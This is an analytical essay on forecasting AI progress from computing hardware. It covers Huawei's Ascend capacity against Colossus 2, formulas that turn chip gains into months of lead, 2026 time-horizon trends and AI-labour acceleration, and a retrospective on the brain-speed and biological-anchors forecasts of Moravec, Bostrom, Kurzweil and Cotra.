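Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents there. Epoch AI's dashboard gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5%.

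Efficiency explains only part of the gap. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity and 5.6 times its power, so it gets roughly 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports a similar advantage, 2.3 times, for Nvidia's GB200 racks over Huawei's 910C system. With Nvidia's efficiency, Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 186,000 H100-equivalents, only a sixth of the lower estimate for Colossus 2.

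The rest of the gap comes from the number of chips. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so matching 1.1 million H100s would take roughly 1.5 million of them. Huawei had sold 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026. If each chip used as much power as those at Horinger, 1.5 million would draw a little over 2 gigawatts, and that much power would be easier to get in China than the chips.

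Building more at Horinger won't change this soon. A fifth AI building, due in early 2028, should add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. That is less computing per megawatt than the first four provide, because its Ascend 950 chips have a lower peak 8-bit speed than the 910C.

Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's output. American export controls restrict its access to foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing output that narrows only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, Epoch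 AI estimates that its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

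## Estimating the change in the pace of progress

Once a forecaster knows how much extra computing a new chip will actually supply, the last step is to convert that amount into time. The calculation depends on whether the gain happens once or repeats with every later generation.

A one-off gain brings a given level of training compute forward by

time gained, in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Here k is the computing the developer gets divided by what the usual trend would have supplied, and g is the factor by which training compute grows each year. With fivefold annual growth, having twice the trend's computing brings a milestone forward by 0.43 years, or about 5 months, and having ten times as much brings it forward by about 17 months. Every later milestone arrives early by the same amount.

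A one-off hardware gain brings capability forward by less than it brings compute forward, because algorithms are improving too. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and doubling the training compute brings a given capability forward by about 3 months. The estimate from time horizons is similar. Doubling the compute makes the tasks a model can complete about 1.4 times as long, and when horizons were doubling every seven months, that increase took about 3 months. A one-off gain saves less time when AI is already improving faster.

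The pace itself changes only if chips keep improving faster than before:

new yearly growth = old yearly growth × (new yearly chip gain ÷ old yearly chip gain)

Suppose a new chip offers twice the speed per dollar that the trend predicts. If later chips improve at the usual 49% a year, the developer stays 5 months ahead of the trend in training compute, which grows fivefold a year. If instead a new generation arrives every two years and each one adds another doubling beyond the trend, training compute grows about sevenfold a year, and the lead keeps growing.

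| Years after the first such chip | Lead if it happens once | Lead if every generation repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 16 months |

A one-off gain and a gain that later generations will repeat look identical on the day of the announcement. Most of Nvidia's past gains came from features that chip makers can add only once or a few times, so forecasters should assume a gain is one-off until a second generation repeats it.

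### A full estimate for one chip

Suppose a chipmaker advertises a new chip as 10 times as fast as the one it sold two years earlier. Part of the gain comes from a number format with half as many bits, so a developer who can't train in that format gets only 5 times the speed. Memory bandwidth has risen only 2.5-fold, and it limits the old chip's speed for half of its running time. The new chip also costs 1.5 times as much.

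| Step | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed | | 10 times |
| Without the smaller number format | 10 ÷ 2 | 5 times |
| Half the work held to the memory gain | 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.5) | 3.3 times |
| Per dollar | 3.3 ÷ 1.5 | 2.2 times |
| Two years of the ordinary trend | 1.49 × 1.49 | 2.2 times |

The chip is exactly on trend, so k is 1 and the time gained is zero. Putting the advertised figure straight into the one-off rule would have predicted a jump of 17 months. The chip is still worth having because training compute keeps growing fivefold a year only if chips like this one keep arriving, so it sustains the pace of progress without raising it.

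Small changes to the example can move the answer by several months.

| Change to the example | Gain compared with the trend | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The chip arrives after 18 months | 1.22 times | 1.5 months sooner |
| The chip arrives after 3 years | 0.67 times | 3 months later |
| The price doubles | 0.75 times | 2 months later |
| The smaller format works throughout | 2 times | 5 months sooner |

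The gain in the last row is so large because halving the bits in the number format also halves the data that the chip has to move, so both the arithmetic and the data movement speed up. Chipmakers can't repeat this step many times.

The trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which alone shifts the answer by about a month and a half in either direction. A developer limited by electricity rather than money can do the same calculation with power draw in place of price and a trend of 34% to 40% a year.

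### What a slowdown in computing would do

These rules give dates and growth rates for training compute. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a change in the growth of computing would do to time horizons. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

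Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow in proportion to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that growth to stay steady, A^β has to rise as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow λ ÷ β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research computing, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research computing

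where growth is the yearly change in the logarithm and γ is the effect of training compute alone, about 0.454. Since OpenAI's research computing and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, the whole multiplier should be about 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, which gives 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89. That is reassuringly close for such uncertain inputs.

If the multiplier stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of time horizons. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

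Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing up to 2030 and assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate. Under these assumptions, computing power would grow at about its past pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
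| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute fall | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because models reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length later, and more of its growth falls in the slow period. The bottom row uses the curve with falling returns, which fitted the Llama and Qwen models slightly better. On that curve, a shortage of computing causes longer delays.

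The most questionable assumption is that only computing limits research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without more chips. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so including researchers changes the result little. AI labour could matter far more, because it can grow much faster than a company's human staff.

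### If chips stopped improving

A forecaster can use this proportional rule to estimate how much the pace of AI progress depends on chips. By Epoch AI's figures, better chips supply about 25% of the growth in training compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth of about 1.5-fold from hardware and 2.5-fold from investment, which gives hardware a 31% share. If OpenAI's research computing grew about 3.3-fold a year, in line with its time horizons, hardware's share is about a third.

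The table shows how long it would take horizons to double if spending kept growing at its old rate and only the chips changed. "Twice the rate" means twice the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is a 2.2-fold gain in speed per dollar every year.

| Chips' share of growth | Chips stop improving | Usual rate | Twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.3 months | 7 months | 5.6 months |
| 33% | 10.5 months | 7 months | 5.2 months |

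AI progress would slow by a quarter to a third if chips stopped improving, and it would speed up by the same amount if Nvidia and its rivals doubled their rate of improvement and kept it up. These effects are fairly modest, given how dramatic either change would be for the chip industry. Neither effect would be immediate, because companies need about two years to turn new chips into large working clusters.

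AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, has asked them a similar question about the past: how much less progress would AI have made over a decade if computing had become cheaper only half as fast? By the proportional rule, it would have made about 12% to 17% less, since halving the rate removes half of the chips' share.

The question is ambiguous because "less progress" has no fixed unit. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, it increases 54-fold in ten years, and at half that rate it increases 7-fold. A researcher who thinks of progress as proportional to computing would answer 86% less, while one who thinks in doublings of the time horizon could hold the same view of AI and answer 15% less.

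Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on the wording. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. The responses are therefore better evidence of researchers' beliefs about hardware than of its actual effects.

At the opposite extreme, 51.2% of participants in an older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), expected unlimited computing to raise the rate of progress by 100% or more. Nearly half expected less than a doubling, which makes sense only if they thought ideas, data or people would soon become the limit.

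### Time horizons in 2026

Newer data provide a hard test of the proportional rule. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR (2026) had found that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The pace has therefore almost doubled in logarithmic terms.

If computing drove the fall in AI progress's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6, computing should also have started doubling almost twice as often, growing 10-fold a year instead of about 3.3-fold. But the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled only about 29% faster since August 2024. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year, and better chips raise that to about 4.5-fold growth in computing, only a quarter faster than before. A 29% speedup would have shortened progress's doubling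 time only to 5.4 months, so something else caused the rest of the fall.

One candidate is the way METR measures time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

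This could explain a burst of progress while the best models were passing through that range, but they had left it by March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown to only about 7 hours since March 2025.

The data are weaker for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that most errors in the human times would have little effect on the doubling time, but couldn't test whether METR's more skilled participants had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong as well as the time horizons. This error would make progress look slower than it was, so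 it can't explain the acceleration.

AI performance on work inside companies may be improving much more slowly than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their own staff's AI tools perform. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

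Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary work. It's weaker evidence about the pace, because four months is short and the internal tasks can get harder as staff delegate more ambitious work. It also doesn't restore the proportional rule, which Whitfill and colleagues fitted to METR's kind of task.

Changes in how developers train models and in who does the research are better explanations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning. They could do this while reinforcement learning was a small part of training, but once it makes up most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as total compute. Kokotajlo therefore expected the pace of progress to fall back towards its long-run average.

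The other explanation is AI labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at internal data on training, benchmarks and staff productivity. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

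That comparison period already includes the reinforcement-learning boom, so the two explanations probably apply to successive stages. Outsiders can't properly check the second explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret some of that evidence. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

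Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra research labour has already doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing, the strongest claims that computing limits research are wrong. Shortages could still appear later, which Davidson considers the most plausible version of the argument.

A forecaster can therefore update the estimate for chips in two ways. If hardware also contributes to the new sources of progress, for example by running more AI researchers, chips still account for 25% of the faster pace. If the new sources don't depend on hardware, chips add the same number of doublings a year as before.

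| Assumption about the faster pace | Chips stop improving | Usual rate | Twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep a 25% share | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Chips add the same amount as before | 4.1 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 months |

The true figure is probably between the two rows, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on but also improve through better training. In both rows, time horizons would still grow faster without chip improvements than they did with them under the seven-month trend.

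### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, has built a model that includes the AI labour that Whitfill and colleagues left out. Its first version extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then combines projections of the leading company's computing power, its human workforce and the research done by AI to estimate when effective compute will reach that level.

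After coding, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still needs chips to run them, so a shortage of computing increasingly holds it back as coding improves. With better taste, the company can get around this shortage by learning more from each experiment.

In the model, the odds that this is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips are close to even. In the median case, with only research taste improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In some of the others, the acceleration dies out until the company gets more computing power, so hardware growth would determine how fast progress continues.

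The December 2025 version gives a rough measure of how much assumptions about computing matter. On Eli Lifland's settings, its median date for full coding automation is the end of 2031, about five years later than in the group's earlier model.

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and human staff | about 1 year |
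| Computing for experiments included as an input | about 1 year |
| Other new estimates | about 1 year |

Assumptions about computing therefore account for up to two of the five years. The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend matters even more. On Kokotajlo's settings, replacing a trend that speeds up over time with a steady exponential moves the forecast date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If that exponential doubles every 4 months, the date is 2030.

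The group has changed its forecasts a lot since then, citing measurements of AI rather than news about chips. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. They also expected computing and staff numbers to grow more slowly. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

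In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) added two other ways of estimating when coding automation will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and how fast AI revenue is growing. They had good reason to, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to replacing a coding team, or whether any finite one does.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its whole human research team, sometime in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

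A chip that beats the trend by 20% makes a given amount of training compute available about six weeks earlier, while one new report on AI labour moved these forecasts by a year or more. Forecasts that change this much within a year are too imprecise to show the effect of a single chip.

### AI that helps to design chips

The AI Futures model leaves out a feedback loop that could make hardware matter more, in which better AI designs better chips that could be used to train better AI. When Lifland adjusted the model's results by hand in 2025, he raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43% to 60%, partly because AI might speed up chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

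There is some evidence that the loop has started. Genewein and colleagues list improvements to production chip circuits among AI's recent achievements, and Amazon's agents made one training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. If that circuit uses 10% of the chip's energy, the whole chip becomes only about 2.4% more efficient. By the one-off rule, that gain puts a developer limited by electricity about five days ahead.

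Shortening the time between chip generations would have a larger effect. Suppose AI cut it from 24 months to 18, and each generation still brought a 2.2-fold gain in speed per dollar. Speed per dollar would then grow 70% a year instead of 49%, and training compute would grow 5.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. By the proportional rule, time horizons would double every 3.3 months instead of every 3.6. Even a large success in chip design would therefore speed up AI progress by only about 8%, unless it also made chips much cheaper or easier to manufacture.

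Chip manufacturing is harder to speed up than chip design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will help most in fields where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and least where they depend on slow or expensive experiments. Circuit design relies mostly on reasoning and simulation, but getting a new manufacturing process to produce enough working chips mostly requires such experiments, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years.

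Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* observes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often focus on hardware limits of this sort. These delays make a fast feedback loop through chip design less likely, but they don't apply to one through software. An algorithm that AI finds today can go into the next training run, but companies have to manufacture a new chip and install it in a data centre before they can use it. At the current pace, time horizons would double six or seven times during the two years companies take to build large clusters with a new chip.

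## Testing the method on earlier hardware-based forecasts

Researchers have used computer speeds to predict when human-level AI will arrive since the 1970s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the forecasts. Most were about right on hardware but much less accurate on what AI would be able to do with it.

### Matching the speed of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's speed on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina's output, which is about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

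100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10^14. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound and counted every signal in the brain to get an upper bound. He assumed about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 connections each, and 100 5-bit signals a second per connection, which gives roughly 10^17 operations per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose a figure in between, 10^16, in *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005).

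All three then extended the trend in computing to find when a machine would reach that speed.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | about $6 million in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | home computer before 2030 | about $1,100 of AI chips at the end of 2025 |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14 | fastest supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
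| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 around 2020 | about $114,000 of AI chips at the end of 2025 |

The two chip prices are based on Epoch AI's figures for speed per dollar, converted to 16-bit arithmetic. They are rough because a whole computer costs more than its chips and Moravec counted general instructions instead of 16-bit operations. The 2004 machine is a cluster of Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that Moravec describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

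Four of the five hardware forecasts were good. Kurzweil's was off by a factor of about 114. If speed per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the $1,000 machine he predicted will arrive in about 2037.

The AI forecasts that accompanied these hardware forecasts did worse. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure for the brain, and Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. He had guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He had also warned that backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Backpropagation is now used to train language models with billions of parameters.

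Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain too. Computerwoche lists his predictions that computers would simulate the entire human brain in 2025 and match human intelligence in 2030. AI Impacts records a separate prediction that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. Language models could chat fluently by 2023, though a strict test with expert judges is harder.

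### An argument about what was holding AI back

Moravec attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became far cheaper, but the money available for each AI project fell just as fast, so researchers were still using machines that ran about a million instructions per second. After 1990, the computing power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

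In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that this proved much. He pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. A lack of knowledge might limit progress in other fields instead. Hanson added that if computing were really the main limit, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

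In Moravec's model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have enough computing by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do all the necessary trial and error. He conceded that in extreme cases something other than computing would limit progress.

He also described an early case of low utilisation. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long communicating that he never got more than about 40 million useful instructions per second, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

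### Simulating a brain on an exascale computer

Some researchers hoped to avoid the software problem by copying the brain directly, and expected exascale computers to be fast enough. Whether they are depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

In 2005, the Swiss-American Blue Brain project planned to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons in real time at 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain, but using the 10^11 neurons from his own 1998 paper gives about 2 × 10^20. A computer running at 10^18 operations per second would therefore simulate a brain 20 to 200 times slower than real time. With the simpler neurons behind Bostrom's upper bound, the same computer would be ten times faster than it needs to be.

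Usable speed is probably much lower. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a simulation resembles the sparse equations of the HPCG test more than the dense ones of HPL. LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10^16 operations per second on HPCG, which is less than Bostrom's upper bound.

The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Its founder, Henry Markram, who also led Blue Brain, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years. The project produced detailed brain atlases and EBRAINS, an online platform for sharing data and simulation software, but no simulation that thinks or behaves like a person.

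Slow hardware can't fully explain this, because the Frontier supercomputer passed an exaflop/s in 2022. Nobody had mapped the connections of a whole human brain, so even a computer of unlimited speed would have had no accurate wiring to simulate. Meanwhile, AI companies built capable language models without copying the brain in any detail.

### Biological anchors

The brain-speed forecasts left out the computation needed for training. A computer running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would take about 6,700 years to perform as many operations as training GPT-4 required.

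Ajeya Cotra corrected this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew the amount, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One was the computing a brain-sized neural network would need to learn long tasks, and the largest was all the computing that animals' brains did during evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

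A simplified version of her calculation is

years to wait = ln(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. It compares Cotra's inputs with later data that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At constant growth, closing the gap would take 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 years at the observed rate.

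The strange biological guesses caused little error by comparison. If the compute needed is ten times higher than Cotra estimated, the wait grows by only one or two years.

Most of the mistake came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they became about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate is 200%, or threefold. This accounts for

ln(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 77%

of the error on a logarithmic scale. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, though she left out the growing length of training runs.

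Her main source on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they would on a transformative AI. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input. Keeping the 16 months would have shortened the 22 years only to 18, so the choice of study mattered more than the adjustment.

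The corrected figure is still uncertain. The simple formula gives 14 years if algorithmic efficiency improves twofold a year and 5 years if it improves fiftyfold, the two ends of Anson Ho's range. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a more elaborate version of Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date fits current opinion, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the model.

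### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was wrong. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI needs at each level of knowledge, and forecasters can plot only the first of these.

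Yudkowsky compares the method to forecasting human-level AI for the year when computers first get 20 watts of power, about what the brain uses. Nobody would make that forecast, because AI uses energy very differently from a brain, and he argues that it uses computing operations just as differently. He also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, which is close to Cotra's median of 32 years.

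Yudkowsky's best argument is a test of the model against past progress. If better algorithms halve the compute needed only every two or three years, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and about twice the compute. Yudkowsky found this absurd, and later estimates of the transformer's advantage over older networks support him.

Cotra's defenders replied that her estimate works best as a soft upper limit, because by the time anyone can afford to train AI by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. This is a fair answer to the criticism that she ignored new methods, but it also makes 2052 a poor central estimate.

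Yudkowsky's technical guesses were mixed. He didn't expect mixtures of experts to succeed, and many leading models now use them. He also suspected that the exact GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. However, he argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better. Astral Codex Ten credits him with being right about the direction.

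Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a more practical criticism. He said that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Using a range for algorithmic progress alone would have made early dates look much more likely.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

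Other forecasters expected hardware to hold AI back. In a 2023 essay on diminishing returns in machine learning, Brian Chau argued that AI chips had improved through one-time steps, such as moving from general processors to GPUs and writing software specially for them. He concluded that AI progress was slowing or would soon slow, and put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 below 5%.

The data on speed per dollar seemed to support Chau for about a year, until Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. He was also right that many gains happen only once, an argument Dettmers repeated in 2025, but new one-time gains kept arriving.

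Chau's larger mistake was about cost. He cited SemiAnalysis's estimate that training a 10-trillion-parameter model would cost about $30 billion and take over two years on a million Nvidia A100 chips. Three years later, Colossus 2 has nearly five times the 16-bit speed of a million A100s. Developers also avoided much of the cost by using mixture-of-experts models instead of the dense model assumed in that estimate.

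Chau advised economists to assume that AI would stay fairly close to its 2023 abilities. Instead, time horizons have grown faster than before. His forecast for 2043 can't be judged yet, but the slowdown he expected hasn't happened.

In the mid-1970s, according to Moravec, experienced engineers also wrote that chips were near their limit because the smallest details were approaching 3 micrometres. Research laboratories already had solutions, and manufacturers adopted them once they needed to. Such warnings can be right about one technique, as with the end of Dennard scaling, without being right about computing as a whole.

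### Four recurring errors

| Error | Who made it | Better practice |
|---|---|---|
| Treating raw speed as sufficient | Moravec, brain-simulation projects | Estimate training compute, and check for missing data and methods |
| Ignoring spending | Moravec, Chau | Forecast budgets separately from chips |
| Misjudging algorithms | Bostrom, Cotra | Use a range of rates |
| Extending one chip trend too far | Kurzweil, Chau | Average over several generations |

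The error about spending is the least obvious, because Moravec knew that tight budgets had held AI back for thirty years. He still assumed that nobody would use the largest machines for it. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when people were plentiful and cheap. He therefore expected human-level AI only once the hardware cost about $1,000. Colossus's owner could justify spending about $7 billion on it because one trained model can serve millions of users.

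Kurzweil predicted spending on computing much better than he predicted how much computing each dollar would buy. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. America's largest technology companies alone will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. His prediction of computing per dollar was wrong because he extrapolated from an unusually fast period of chip progress.

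Most of the successful predictions were about quantities with long records. Moravec's price trend covered nearly a century of machines, from mechanical calculators to microchips, so it didn't depend on any one technology. Bostrom used two doubling times instead of one, and both of his time windows for supercomputers were correct. Cotra forecast spending and chip prices separately, so later reviewers could find and replace the faulty input.

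### Whether the dates were luck

Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates of around 2030 now look reasonable compared with current forecasts such as those of the AI Futures Project. Some people conclude that hardware forecasts were roughly right about dates for the wrong reasons, while Yudkowsky thinks they had no predictive value.

Moravec's full record favours Yudkowsky, because Moravec gave so many dates that one was likely to look right eventually. In the 1970s, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that machines might match people by the following decade. By the end of the 1970s, Moravec thought a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about 20 years. In 1999, *Rise of the Robots* gave 2040 for a robot with human intelligence.

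The dates near 2030 also partly result from errors that cancelled out. Moravec greatly underestimated how much computing AI would need, because he left out most of the computing needed for training. He also underestimated how much companies would pay for it. If computing power doubles every year, as he believed in 1998, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only ten years. So a roughly correct date is weak evidence that the estimate behind it was sound.

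Moravec's hardware-based forecasts still had some predictive value. In the 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec said they were far too slow, and he was right. In 1998 many experienced researchers expected human-level AI to take centuries, and his forecast of a few decades now looks much closer than theirs. He had also noticed that as computers got faster, programs that learned from examples replaced hand-written ones, which is largely how modern AI developed.

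Hardware reasoning could therefore rule out dates that were far too early or far too late, narrowing the arrival of human-level AI to a few decades. Choosing a year within that range required knowing how fast algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and most of these forecasters either guessed those rates or left them out.
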